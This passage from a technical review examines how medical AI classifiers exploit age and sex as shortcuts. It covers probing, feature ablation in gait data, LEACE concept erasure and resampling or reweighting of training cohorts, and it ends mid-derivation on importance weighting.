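Diagnosis could explain part of the signal, since some diseases are more common at certain ages or in one sex. To control for it, the researchers clustered the samples in each organ by the wording of the pathologist's diagnosis. In the breast, one cluster consisted mainly of fibroadenomas, a benign type of lump. Women aged 20 to 34 accounted for 30% of that cluster but only 10% of all breast samples. When they measured the AUC only among samples in the same cluster, it fell by an average of 0.022 for age and 0.010 for sex. The fall for age was larger in some organs, from 0.669 to 0.604 in the liver and from 0.850 to 0.788 in the ovary.

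They also trained three other versions. The first sampled the sexes or age groups equally often. The second trained on small sets, each drawn from a single diagnosis cluster and containing one sample from every sex or age group, so that diagnosis could contribute less to the prediction. The third, a control, used the same kind of sets but ignored diagnosis.

| Training data | AUC for sex | AUC for age group |
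|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.828 | 0.733 |
| Equal sampling of each sex or age group | 0.822 | 0.726 |
| Small balanced groups, any diagnosis | 0.702 | 0.670 |
| Small balanced groups, same diagnosis cluster | 0.697 | 0.653 |

With balancing within diagnoses, the AUC for sex fell from 0.822 to 0.697. The control shows that nearly all of this fall came from training in small groups, which changed how many samples the network saw and how it combined their errors. Restricting the groups to one diagnosis cluster accounted for only 0.005 for sex and 0.017 for age, so the fall is not evidence that balancing removed much of the information about sex. The upper and lower halves of the age column are not strictly comparable, because two organs had too few patients in some age groups for the grouped training.

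Tissue therefore seems to contain information about age and sex that broad diagnosis does not explain. The clusters are too coarse to rule out differences in severity, treatment or the reason for a biopsy. Chen and colleagues suggest that, in the breast, the network may detect the shrinking of glandular tissue with age. They did not test this, or whether any diagnostic classifier uses the information about age and sex.

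### From presence to dependence

A linear probe can detect features that a network doesn't use, contrary to a common belief described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Glocker and colleagues show this with points that differ in colour and shape, and their example can be adapted to disease and sex. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, the disease score is z₁ + z₂, and z₁ − z₂ is positive in men and negative in women. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 recognises sex perfectly. A man and a woman can still have the same disease score, because whatever sex adds to one number it subtracts from the other.

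For any linear final layer with weights w, the gap between the average scores of men and women with the same diagnosis is

w · (m − f)

where m and f are their average embeddings. A linear probe can succeed whenever m and f are far enough apart relative to the spread of patients around them. The average score differs between the sexes only if w also gives weight to that difference, and training a probe never involves w. A failed probe is more informative about use. A linear probe could simply copy w, so if even the best one performs at chance, the disease score cannot rank one sex above the other.

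Networks can also encode properties that are irrelevant to their task, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in experiments with artificial strings of characters. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information without losing accuracy on the task.

Rane, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DeepRepViz*, tried to measure dependence more directly by including the final layer's weights, w. Their score multiplies a linear probe's R² by the absolute cosine of the angle between the probe's weights and w. It is zero if the embedding contains no linear information about sex or if the two sets of weights are at right angles. In a network that identified chronic alcohol users from brain scans, the score for sex was 0.35. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both were at least 0.35.

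That is better evidence of dependence than a probe alone, but Rane and colleagues accepted a reviewer's point that a high score could reflect either a confounder or a feature that matters for the prediction. Sharma also found that how much a foundation model encoded about age and sex did not predict how far its diagnoses depended on them. Probing establishes that the information is available to a classifier, but showing that a diagnosis depends on it requires changing that information and checking whether the diagnosis changes too.

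## Ablation and erasure studies: what is lost when age and sex are removed

Researchers can test whether a classifier's diagnosis depends on age and sex by removing that information from its input, retraining it and measuring how far its AUC falls. If the input consists of hand-crafted features, such as stride duration, they can drop the features that reflect age (feature ablation) or subtract the part of each feature that age predicts. An embedding usually spreads information about age over many numbers, so researchers have to erase a direction that encodes age instead. Either way, a fall in AUC is hard to interpret because age and disease often affect the same measurements.

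### Dropping gait features that depend on walking speed

*Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (Wang, Xia and Zhang, 2026) audits a classifier that diagnoses neurological diseases from the way people walk. The data were a public set of five-minute recordings from sensors under the feet of 63 people: 16 healthy, 15 with Parkinson's disease, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The healthy people had a median age of 35, compared with 47 for Huntington's disease, 62 for ALS and 68 for Parkinson's disease. They also walked faster than the patients.

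The researchers summarised each walk in 37 features. Nine were average durations and similar quantities that depend directly on walking speed. The other 28 described how much the strides varied, how they fluctuated over time and how the left foot differed from the right. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.832, the average of four AUCs for telling each group from the other three.

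For Parkinson disease, age alone gave an AUC of 0.832, while the gait features gave only 0.699. Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index together gave 0.812 without any gait data, and the difference from 0.832 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.70).

Wang and colleagues at first underestimated how well the body measurements performed, because they used a random forest for this baseline too and got an AUC of only 0.751. The decision trees in a random forest divide people at thresholds, such as above or below age 50, and with 63 people they can make only a few coarse divisions. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights suits a risk that rises steadily with age, and it raised the baseline AUC to 0.812. A poorly chosen baseline model therefore makes a classifier look less confounded than it is. The researchers then tried four types of model for every set of features and reported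 the best, which treats the baselines and the gait features alike but makes all the AUCs slightly too high.

When they dropped the nine features tied to walking speed, the AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.755 (P = 0.008).

### Regressing out age and walking speed

Wang and colleagues also kept all 37 features but subtracted the part of each that age and walking speed could predict. For each feature x, they fitted a linear regression to the training participants:

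x̂ = a + b × age + c × speed

They then replaced x with the remainder, x − x̂, for both training and test participants. The AUC fell to 0.756, almost the same as after dropping the nine features.

| Gait features used | People | AUC, all four groups | AUC, Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 63 | 0.832 | 0.812 |
| All 37, age and speed regressed out | 63 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| 28, without those tied to speed | 63 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
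| 28, without those tied to speed, ages matched | 28 | 0.585 | 0.789 |

These losses don't all come from confounding. Parkinson disease slows people down, so removing walking speed also removes a real effect of the disease, much as matching on symptoms removes real effects of COVID-19. Dropping the nine features also left some information about speed, since all 12 features that measure variability still correlated with it.

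In a subset of 28 people matched by age, the 28 remaining features had an AUC of 0.585 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.72), while the full set of 37 had an AUC of 0.791. Because the people were matched by age, the difference probably comes from walking speed, which may reflect either the diseases or other differences between the groups. Both AUCs are imprecise because each group had only seven people.

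Huntington's disease was the exception. Its AUC barely changed when the researchers regressed out age and speed, and did not fall after age matching. The features that identified it were highly variable strides and a loss of the usual pattern from one stride to the next, which agrees with earlier descriptions of the disease. The result comes from only 19 patients, and nobody has yet repeated it in another group.

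Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on a second dataset, with 63 people who had Parkinson disease and 47 healthy people of similar age. Gait features gave an AUC of 0.828, age alone gave 0.545 and walking speed alone gave 0.746. Dropping the nine speed-related features lowered the AUC by only 0.003, but regressing out age and speed lowered it by 0.087. The remaining features could apparently replace the missing nine. Ablation measures only the performance a classifier cannot recover from the remaining features, so a small drop does not show that the classifier did not use the confounder.

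### When regression adds information about age

Regressing out a confounder can also make the confounder easier for a classifier to use. Suppose a feature records whether a patient has a symptom, as 0 or 1. After regression on age, everyone without the symptom has the residual −(a + b × age), where a and b are the fitted intercept and slope, and a decision tree can recover their exact age from it. The residual has no linear correlation with age in the training data, but it contains more information about age than the original feature.

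Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounders can leak information. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case, in which researchers predicted cognitive test scores from speech features. Their predictions became slightly more accurate after they removed sex, age and education, although this should have left less useful information in the features. The researchers attribute the gain to leakage, which they consider most likely when there are many features and the confounders correlate strongly with the outcome.

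### Projecting age and sex out of an embedding

For embeddings, the simplest form of erasure removes the direction in which the average older patient differs from the average younger one. Sharma calculated this difference for patients above and below 60, and the corresponding difference between men and women. He then adjusted the two directions to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other. Calling them u₁ and u₂, the erased embedding is

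z′ = z − (z · u₁)u₁ − (z · u₂)u₂

Each subtraction removes the patient's position along one direction and leaves all directions at right angles to it unchanged. The researcher then trains a new final layer on z′.

In the two-number embedding from the discussion of probes, the disease score was z₁ + z₂, and the difference z₁ − z₂ encoded sex. Projecting out sex replaces both numbers with their average, (z₁ + z₂)/2. This leaves the disease score unchanged, even though a probe could identify sex perfectly before the projection. If the disease score had depended on z₁ alone, the projection would have changed it.

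### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a more thorough method with a mathematical guarantee. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a patient's group if and only if all groups have the same average embedding. Equal averages are sufficient because any linear score then has the same average in every group. Under cross-entropy or any other convex measure of error, replacing each patient's score with the group's average does not increase the error. That average is the same for every group, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the linear classifier.

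Many transformations can make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with age or sex, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original embedding.

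LEACE also works for age in years, removing every linear correlation between age and the embedding. Sharma's projection removes only the average difference between patients above and below 60. On PAPILA, a linear probe could still predict age in years after this projection, with an R² of 0.09 to 0.19, whereas LEACE reduced the R² to zero. LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and to the patients used to fit it.

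### Why erasure can overcorrect

When age and diagnosis are related, making the average embeddings of older and younger patients equal also removes the difference due to disease. In the example cohort, 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are ill. Suppose a linear score measures only the disease and averages d points higher in ill patients than in healthy ones. Older patients then average 0.6d more than younger ones because more of them are ill. Erasure removes this difference, so any linear score that remains must be 0.6d lower for an older patient than for a younger one with the same signs of disease.

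Ill older patients then average only 0.4d more than healthy younger ones, and such pairs make up 64% of those compared in the AUC. For the subtle sign in the optic disc, where d is half a standard deviation, the whole-cohort AUC becomes 0.59. This is lower than the 0.64 the sign gives alone, even though the sign is unrelated to ageing.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if an attribute is associated with the diagnosis, no embedding can have the same average for every value of that attribute, both overall and within each diagnosis, and still keep a linear signal for the disease. They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the attribute. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

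After He and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about the tube, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73% of the loss came from pairs in which only one patient had a tube, as the theory predicts. A small neural network lost only 0.021, so most of the disease information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use. When they instead equalised the averages separately among ill and healthy patients, the linear classifier's AUC recovered to 0.865.

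They also tested the method from *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), which regresses protected attributes out of chest X-ray embeddings. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier for a small neural network to detect, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original embeddings. The method subtracts the full average difference between patients with and without a tube, including the part due to the collapsed lung, which creates a new difference between patients whose lungs are in the same condition.

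Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they differ from age and sex as confounders, and removing age or sex may cause losses of a different size. The algebra still applies to any attribute linked to the diagnosis.

### A matched test for shared biology

Sharma's test is meant to show whether AUC falls after erasure because the classifier relied on a shortcut or because the disease changes the embedding in the same direction as ageing does.

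He paired each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age. He then trained a new final layer on the matched patients, erased age and sex, retrained the layer and measured the fall in AUC. The fall should disappear in this comparison if it came from a shortcut, and remain if it came from an overlap.

Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, so Sharma added a control. He shuffled the ages and sexes among the matched patients, calculated new directions from the shuffled values and erased those. The excess cost is

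excess = cost of erasing real age and sex − average cost of erasing shuffled age and sex

In one set of early-layer embeddings, erasing real age and sex lowered performance by 0.023 after matching, but the shuffled control lowered it by 0.024, so the drop was not evidence of overlap. Because a single set of pairs can also mislead by chance, the test was repeated with 20 different matchings. A result counted as an overlap only if real erasure lowered performance more than the control did in at least 18 of them, and by at least 0.001 on average.

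Matching also removes real differences in risk, so "shortcut" in this test includes any use of age as a risk factor, even a clinically valid one.

### Checks with planted signals

Sharma checked the test on cases where he knew the right answer. He first widened the age gap between glaucoma patients and controls in ODIR-5K from 5.3 to 9.3 years by selecting younger controls. For RETFound, the drop in performance from erasure on all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess drop after age matching hardly changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, which is the correct result because the younger controls only added confounding.

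He then created an artificial overlap by shifting the embeddings of all ill patients toward greater age. On ODIR-5K, the excess drop in performance rose from −0.001 to 0.004 with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and to 0.007 with half a standard deviation. In chest X-rays, the same shifts gave 0.010 and 0.024. When he instead created the overlap by making the diagnosis depend on each patient's position along the age direction, the test did not detect it, because the classifier could rebuild most of the erased signal from other directions.

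When Sharma created artificial diagnoses that depended on true age and an unrelated feature, the test wrongly found an overlap in three of six attempts with DINOv2, though in none of six with RETFound. The false excess losses reached 0.005, so he took that as the smallest effect the test can detect.

### Results for glaucoma and chest X-rays

Sharma applied the test to six foundation models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays. The retinal photographs came from PAPILA (420 eyes, 87 with glaucoma) and ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes, 316 with glaucoma). The X-ray patients had an enlarged heart or pleural effusion and were on average about five years older than the healthy controls. The table gives the range across the three models in each setting.

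| Diagnosis | Cost on all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Pleural effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | Within 0.001 of zero | Within 0.001 of zero |

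Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. On PAPILA, the loss disappeared once Sharma matched 79 pairs on age. Classifiers trained on the matched eyes reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex alone predicted glaucoma no better than chance, so the embeddings still contained signs of the disease.

Matching only on age gave misleading results in four of the 12 combinations, one for glaucoma on ODIR-5K and three for enlarged hearts. Erasure still caused a small excess drop in performance in nearly every matching, which would normally indicate an overlap. But the sex ratio still differed between ill and healthy patients, so sex could help predict the diagnosis, and erasing it removed that advantage. When Sharma also matched on sex, the excess drops disappeared without any meaningful loss of pairs. PAPILA had too few pairs to repeat this check.

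Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every drop in performance after erasure. His planted signals suggest that the evidence for this is stronger for X-rays than for retinal images. With RETFound on ODIR-5K, the smaller planted overlap increased the drop on all patients by 0.059 but the excess drop by only 0.005. At that ratio, an overlap that explained the entire real drop of 0.022 would leave an excess of about 0.002, which is too small for the test to detect. Ageing and glaucoma could therefore still share some features in these embeddings. For enlarged hearts on X-rays, using the larger DINOv2 model, a planted overlap that increased the drop on all patients by 0.025 increased the excess by 0.010. If an overlap explained the real drop of 0.023, it should have left an excess of about 0.009, but Sharma found only 0.0002.

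The drop in performance after erasing age and sex did not track how well a probe could predict age. On PAPILA, the probe's R² was about half as high for DINOv2 as for RETFound, yet erasure lowered DINOv2's performance more, by 0.090 against 0.057. On ODIR-5K, DINOv2 had the smallest drop of the three models. Even with the same foundation model, the final layer's dependence on age varied with the dataset used to train it.

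A classifier may not depend heavily on age even when age is strongly linked to the disease. Age and sex alone predicted cataract on ODIR-5K with an AUC of 0.725, but the foundation models reached about 0.97 on all eyes and 0.96 on age-matched ones. Cataract clouds the lens and is easy to see in a photograph, so age adds little.

### Age after erasure and fine-tuning

LEACE erasure prevents a linear final layer from using age, but a more flexible classifier may still use it. Sharma trained a network with one hidden layer to identify patients aged 60 or over from RETFound's embeddings of ODIR-5K. Its AUC was 0.722 before erasure and 0.721 afterwards, while a linear probe on the erased embeddings did no better than chance. On PAPILA, the small network's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.774. A developer who checks erasure only with a linear probe could therefore wrongly conclude that age is gone.

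Further training can also make a classifier more dependent on age. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks to detect glaucoma. On PAPILA, the overall AUC hardly changed, going from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837 across three runs. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The gap between the AUC on all eyes and the AUC on age-matched eyes grew from 0.04 to about 0.10.

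On ODIR-5K, the same procedure raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the improvement remained in age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K is much larger than PAPILA and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, but the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Since the overall AUC on PAPILA barely changed, ordinary testing would not have revealed the stronger dependence on age.

### Erasure and missed disease in younger patients

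A classifier that gives younger patients lower scores should miss more disease among them, and erasing age should reduce the difference in missed disease between age groups. To test this on CheXpert, Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove age, sex and race together from the embeddings. They then trained small neural networks on the embeddings and measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier labelled as having none.

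With BiomedCLIP embeddings, underdiagnosis was 16.7 percentage points higher in patients under 40 than in those aged 60 to 80, the largest group. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure also lowered the average AUC over all findings by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

The difference between the models may reflect how much age information survived erasure. Afterward, a small network could barely predict age group from BiomedCLIP (AUC 0.56) but did better from RAD-DINO (0.69), from which it could also still identify sex (0.99). Two models are too few to establish this pattern, and some of the change may not be due to age because the erasure targeted three attributes at once.

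With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 was 2.7 points below that of the 60-to-80 group before erasure and 3.5 points above it afterwards. This is the expected effect of removing a term that raises older patients' scores and lowers younger patients'. It also suggests that erasure may produce more false alarms in healthy young people, which Askari and Golnari did not report.

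### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

An earlier method uses training to vary the amount of age information by degrees. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict both disease and age from a shared embedding. They multiplied the gradient from the age prediction by a chosen factor before it reached the shared layers. A positive factor increased the age information in the embedding, a negative one reduced it, and zero gave ordinary training. They trained five networks at each of 25 factors, which gave them 125 to compare for each dataset.

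Brown and colleagues measured how accurately a linear probe could predict age from each network and how much the network's error rates changed with age. They conclude that a shortcut is present if networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven error rates. For pleural effusion in chest X-rays, they found a weak correlation between the two measures (magnitude 0.22, P = 0.016). The magnitude rose to 0.67 when they dropped patients to widen the age gap between ill and healthy people from three years to 11. When they dropped patients to make the ages similar, they found no significant correlation.

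Brown and colleagues also examined a classifier for skin conditions that missed more acne in older patients. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those without it, and the embedding contained a lot of information about age, but the correlation was not significant (0.18, P = 0.07). They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older skin. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the conclusions differ mainly because only the effusion result was statistically significant. The method tests whether dependence on age is detectable and does not measure its strength.

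Their most informative comparison is between networks that encoded age equally well but were trained on different data. They selected networks whose embeddings let a probe predict age to within about nine years. For people with the same diagnosis, the odds of a positive prediction changed by an average of only 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on patients of similar age, compared with 47% in those trained with the 11-year gap.

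## How resampling and reweighting work

Brown and colleagues found in their experiments that networks trained on patients of similar age depended far less on age. Resampling and reweighting are meant to achieve the same result with the patients already in a developer's dataset. Resampling changes how often each patient appears in training, and reweighting changes how much the model's error on each patient counts. Either can balance prevalence across age and sex groups.

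The example cohort contains 400 older ill, 100 older healthy, 100 younger ill and 400 younger healthy patients.

### Dropping and repeating patients

The simplest method is to drop patients at random until every combination of age group and diagnosis is the same size as the smallest. In the cohort, the developer keeps all 100 older healthy patients and all 100 younger ill patients, and picks 100 at random from each of the other two combinations. This leaves 400 patients for training and discards the other 600.

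Building a matched training set also drops patients. Exact matching on age group gives the same result as random dropping, while matching on age in years would also reduce the age differences within each group.

Repeating patients keeps all of them in the data and shows the rare combinations more often. If each older healthy patient and each younger ill patient appears four times, every combination supplies 400 draws, or 1,600 in total. Programs usually do this without copying files, by picking a combination at random, with equal chances, and then picking a patient from it.

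Random draws balance the data only on average. A network adjusts its values after each small batch of patients, and a batch of 32 drawn from the original cohort has a 3% chance of containing no younger ill patients. A stratified batch contains a fixed number of patients, such as eight, from each combination of age group and illness, so every adjustment uses balanced data.

The names of these methods vary. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, call dropping examples "subsetting" and repeating them "upsampling", and note that other researchers call the second "reweighting".

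### Weights

Reweighting shows every patient once and multiplies each one's contribution to the training error by

weight = P(group) × P(diagnosis) / P(group and diagnosis)

The numerator is the share of patients who would have this combination if group and diagnosis were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and those more common than expected get a weight below 1. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, credit the formula to Kamiran and Calders.

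Half of the example cohort is older and half is ill, so the numerator is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Older ill patients and younger healthy patients each make up 40% of the cohort, so both groups get a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Older healthy patients and younger ill patients each make up 10%, so they get a weight of 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5.

| | Older, ill | Older, healthy | Younger, ill | Younger, healthy | Total |
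|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| After dropping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| After repeating | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| After reweighting | 400 × 0.625 = 250 | 100 × 2.5 = 250 | 100 × 2.5 = 250 | 400 × 0.625 = 250 | 1,000 |

All three methods bring prevalence to 50% in both age groups, so the prior log odds are zero for everyone and only the image evidence helps to predict the diagnosis. In the model with one number for age and one for the subtle sign, the first gradient for the age weight falls from 0.30 to zero, while the gradient for the sign weight stays at 0.125. Age therefore never reduces the errors from which the network learns the sign.

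The formula does not change the overall prevalence. Suppose only 80 of the 500 older patients and 20 of the 500 younger ones were ill. Ill patients would again get weights of 0.625 and 2.5, healthy ones would get weights close to 1, and prevalence would become 10% in both age groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used the simpler weight 1 / P(group and diagnosis), which gives every combination of group and diagnosis the same total weight. In this cohort, it would raise prevalence to 50% in both age groups, and the network's predicted probabilities of illness would be far too high for the original population.

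### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative than its size suggests, because a few patients have a large influence on the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an average with the same random error, assuming that individual patients vary equally. For weights ω₁, ω₂ and so on, it is

n_eff = (Σωᵢ)² / Σωᵢ²

In the cohort, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. Repeating patients also gives 640, because showing some patients four times as often amounts to giving them four times the weight. The 1,600 draws contain no more information than the 1,000 patients they come from. Dropping patients instead leaves a sample of 400.

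The effective sample size falls quickly as exceptions become rarer. In a cohort of n patients with this symmetrical layout and a share λ of exceptions, reweighting gives an effective sample size of 4λ(1 − λ)n, and dropping patients leaves 2λn. With 1,000 patients and 1% exceptions, that would be about 40 after reweighting and 20 after dropping. Reweighting never gives more than twice the effective sample size of dropping, and no method can replace the missing exceptions.

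### Why equal numbers of older and younger patients are not enough

The example cohort already has 500 older and 500 younger patients, so equalising only the age groups would change nothing. Even in a cohort with unequal age groups, a weight that depends only on age leaves the prevalence at each age unchanged, because it multiplies the ill and healthy patients of that age by the same factor.

Equalising the numbers of ill and healthy patients also leaves the link between age and disease unchanged, because it multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both age groups. In the cohort, those odds are 4 to 1 for older patients and 1 to 4 for younger ones, a ratio of 16, and no weight that depends only on the diagnosis can change that ratio.

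Balancing batches by group can therefore leave a confounder in place. The toolkit from Tan and colleagues loads the same number of samples from each group in every batch. With two age groups, half of each batch would be older patients, and 80% of them would still be ill. The toolkit offers separate methods for removing the link between age and illness.

Balancing diagnoses can make the shortage of exceptions worse. In a bird-recognition task, LaBonte and colleagues dropped images from the larger class until the classes were equal in size. The larger class included a small group of exceptions, land birds pictured over water, and this group shrank by a factor of 3.3. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell. Dropping healthy patients at random would similarly shrink an already small group of older healthy patients.

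In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) call methods that make group and diagnosis independent "joint balancing". Dropping, repeating and weighting examples all do this if they operate on combinations of group and diagnosis.

### Age and sex together

To balance age and sex together, a developer has to treat each combination of the two as a group. In the earlier example, prevalence was 80% among older men and younger women and 20% among older women and younger men. Weights based on age alone, or on sex alone, would all equal 1. With four age-sex groups, the formula again gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5, and prevalence becomes 50% in each group.

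Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing one confounder can work poorly if another is overlooked. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high, and added a strip of red or blue noise that usually matched the answer. On test images in which colour was unrelated to the answer, a network trained on the original data was right 72% of the time, but only 38% in the worst combination of colour and answer. Jointly balancing colour and answer in the training data raised these figures to 88% and 84%. When the position of a green cross also predicted the answer in training, balancing by colour but not by the cross's position gave only 65% and 56%. Medical training data balanced by age carry the same risk if the ill patients are still mostly men.

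Five age groups, two sexes and two diagnoses already make 20 combinations, and in a cohort of 1,000 some of these may contain only a few patients.

### Age in years

Wide age groups leave age differences inside each group, and narrow ones contain too few patients. Weights can avoid this choice, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(group) gives an equivalent form:

weight = P(diagnosis) / P(diagnosis given group)

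A baseline model that uses only demographics can estimate the weight's denominator for any age and sex. If half of a cohort is ill but the baseline gives a 50-year-old woman a 5% risk, her weight is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 if she is ill and 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 if she is healthy.

The weights are accurate only if the baseline model is. A logistic regression with separate terms for age and sex would predict 50% for everyone in the example of older men and younger women, so it would assign equal weights and change nothing. The regression also needs a term for the combination of age and sex. Developers can check the result by recalculating the standardised mean difference, d, with the weights applied, and by comparing prevalence across combinations of age and sex.

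Large age gaps also produce extreme weights. If half of the patients are ill, and age is normally distributed with the same spread in ill and healthy patients, the effective sample size works out as

n_eff = 4n / (3 + e^(d²))

The effective sample size after reweighting is 93% of the cohort when the age gap is d = 0.5 and 70% when it is d = 1. In the Parkinson voice recordings, where d = 1.84, it is about 12%, or roughly 30 of the 253 people. Capping the largest weights makes the result more stable but leaves part of the link between age and disease in place.

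### Combinations with no patients

Neither reweighting nor resampling can correct for a combination of demographic group and diagnosis that has no patients. PAPILA, for example, has no confirmed glaucoma among people under 47, so prevalence in that group stays at zero whatever weight the healthy eyes get. The weight formula would divide by zero, oversampling would have no patients to repeat, and undersampling every combination to the size of the smallest would leave no patients at all.

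A developer can recruit younger patients with glaucoma, or train only on ages at which the dataset contains both ill and healthy people, which leaves the classifier untested outside that range. Merging the empty group with a neighbouring one makes the formula work again, but the youngest people in the merged group are still all healthy, so age still predicts the diagnosis within it.

Nearly empty combinations are almost as bad. If the example cohort had one younger ill patient and 499 younger healthy ones, the ill patient would get a weight of about 200. The network could then greatly reduce its error by recognising incidental details of that patient's photograph.

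### Features that respond to both age and disease

Schrouff and colleagues proved that joint balancing gives the best classifier for any strength of the link between group and diagnosis if two conditions hold. First, among patients with the same diagnosis, the signs of disease must be unrelated to the group. Second, within each group, the rest of the image must be unrelated to both the diagnosis and the signs of disease. The subtle sign in the example cohort meets the first condition by assumption.

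The retinal nerve fibre layer thins with both age and glaucoma, so a thin layer still predicts glaucoma after the training data are balanced by age. A network can therefore keep using it, and older healthy eyes will tend to get higher glaucoma scores than younger healthy ones.

In another version of the digit experiment, the colour of the strip depended on both the answer and the group. A network trained on jointly balanced data was right 90% of the time on similar images. On images where the colour depended only on the group, its accuracy fell to 67% overall and to zero in the worst combination. This change is more severe than any that ageing causes in the eye, because glaucoma will still thin the nerve fibre layer in future patients.

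### Propensity matching as a sampling method

*Evaluating the sampling effect of propensity score matching for reducing selection bias* (Roh, Yum and colleagues, 2026) compared matching, as a way to prepare training data, with 11 standard resampling methods, which mostly aim to equalise the numbers of ill and healthy people. The data were tables of measurements rather than images, covering 628 people in a dementia study, 3,772 thyroid test records, and 253,680 responses to a health survey that asked about heart disease.

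They estimated each person's propensity score from age and sex, plus education and income where available. They then matched each person in the smaller diagnostic group with either one or four people from the larger group, with no limit on how much the scores within a match could differ.

In the heart disease data, d for age was 0.87. Randomly dropping healthy people or repeating ill ones left it at 0.87, and a method that creates artificial patients and then removes those that conflict with their neighbours increased it to 1.22. This confirms on real data that balancing diagnoses does not remove the link with age. Matching reduced d to 0.07 with four partners and to 0.00 with one.

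Balance was less exact in the small dementia dataset, where differences of up to 0.11 remained after one-to-one matching, although the paper's text puts all of them below 0.01. In the thyroid data, the researchers also matched on age alone. Men had made up 31% of one diagnostic group and 22% of the other, and matching on age left them at 31% and 24%. Matching on both age and sex gave 23.6% in each. (The paper calls the larger group the patients, but the smaller group has the high hormone levels that indicate an underactive thyroid, so the labels appear to be reversed.)

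The effect on accuracy differed between datasets. Matching with four partners gave the highest AUC for dementia, where the groups had hardly differed in age, but that result is based on only 51 people with the outcome. In the thyroid data, every method performed almost equally well because a single hormone measurement is nearly enough to make the diagnosis. For heart disease, matching lowered the AUC, and Roh and colleagues conclude that it can remove useful information when age is strongly linked to the disease.

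Successful balancing should produce much of that fall. Judging by the sample sizes, Roh and colleagues probably resampled only the training data, so the people they tested still had the original age gap. With a d of 0.87, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.73 among them, and a classifier that has learned to ignore age loses that advantage. A test on age-matched people would have shown whether the classifier had also become worse at recognising the disease.

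One-to-one matching also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, while matching with four partners gave more reliable ones. The change in prevalence probably explains part of this. The smaller group made up 8% to 9% of the original data, but 50% of the training data with one partner per person and 20% with four.

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights can lose their effect if training goes on long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share was no longer clearly related to the weights. Dropping images from one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the remaining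 images did not undo it.

The formula for the error shows why. Call a patient's margin m the distance of the score from zero on the correct side, so that m = s for an ill patient and m = −s for a healthy one. Once m is large, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), and giving the patient a weight ω changes this to

ω × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log ω))

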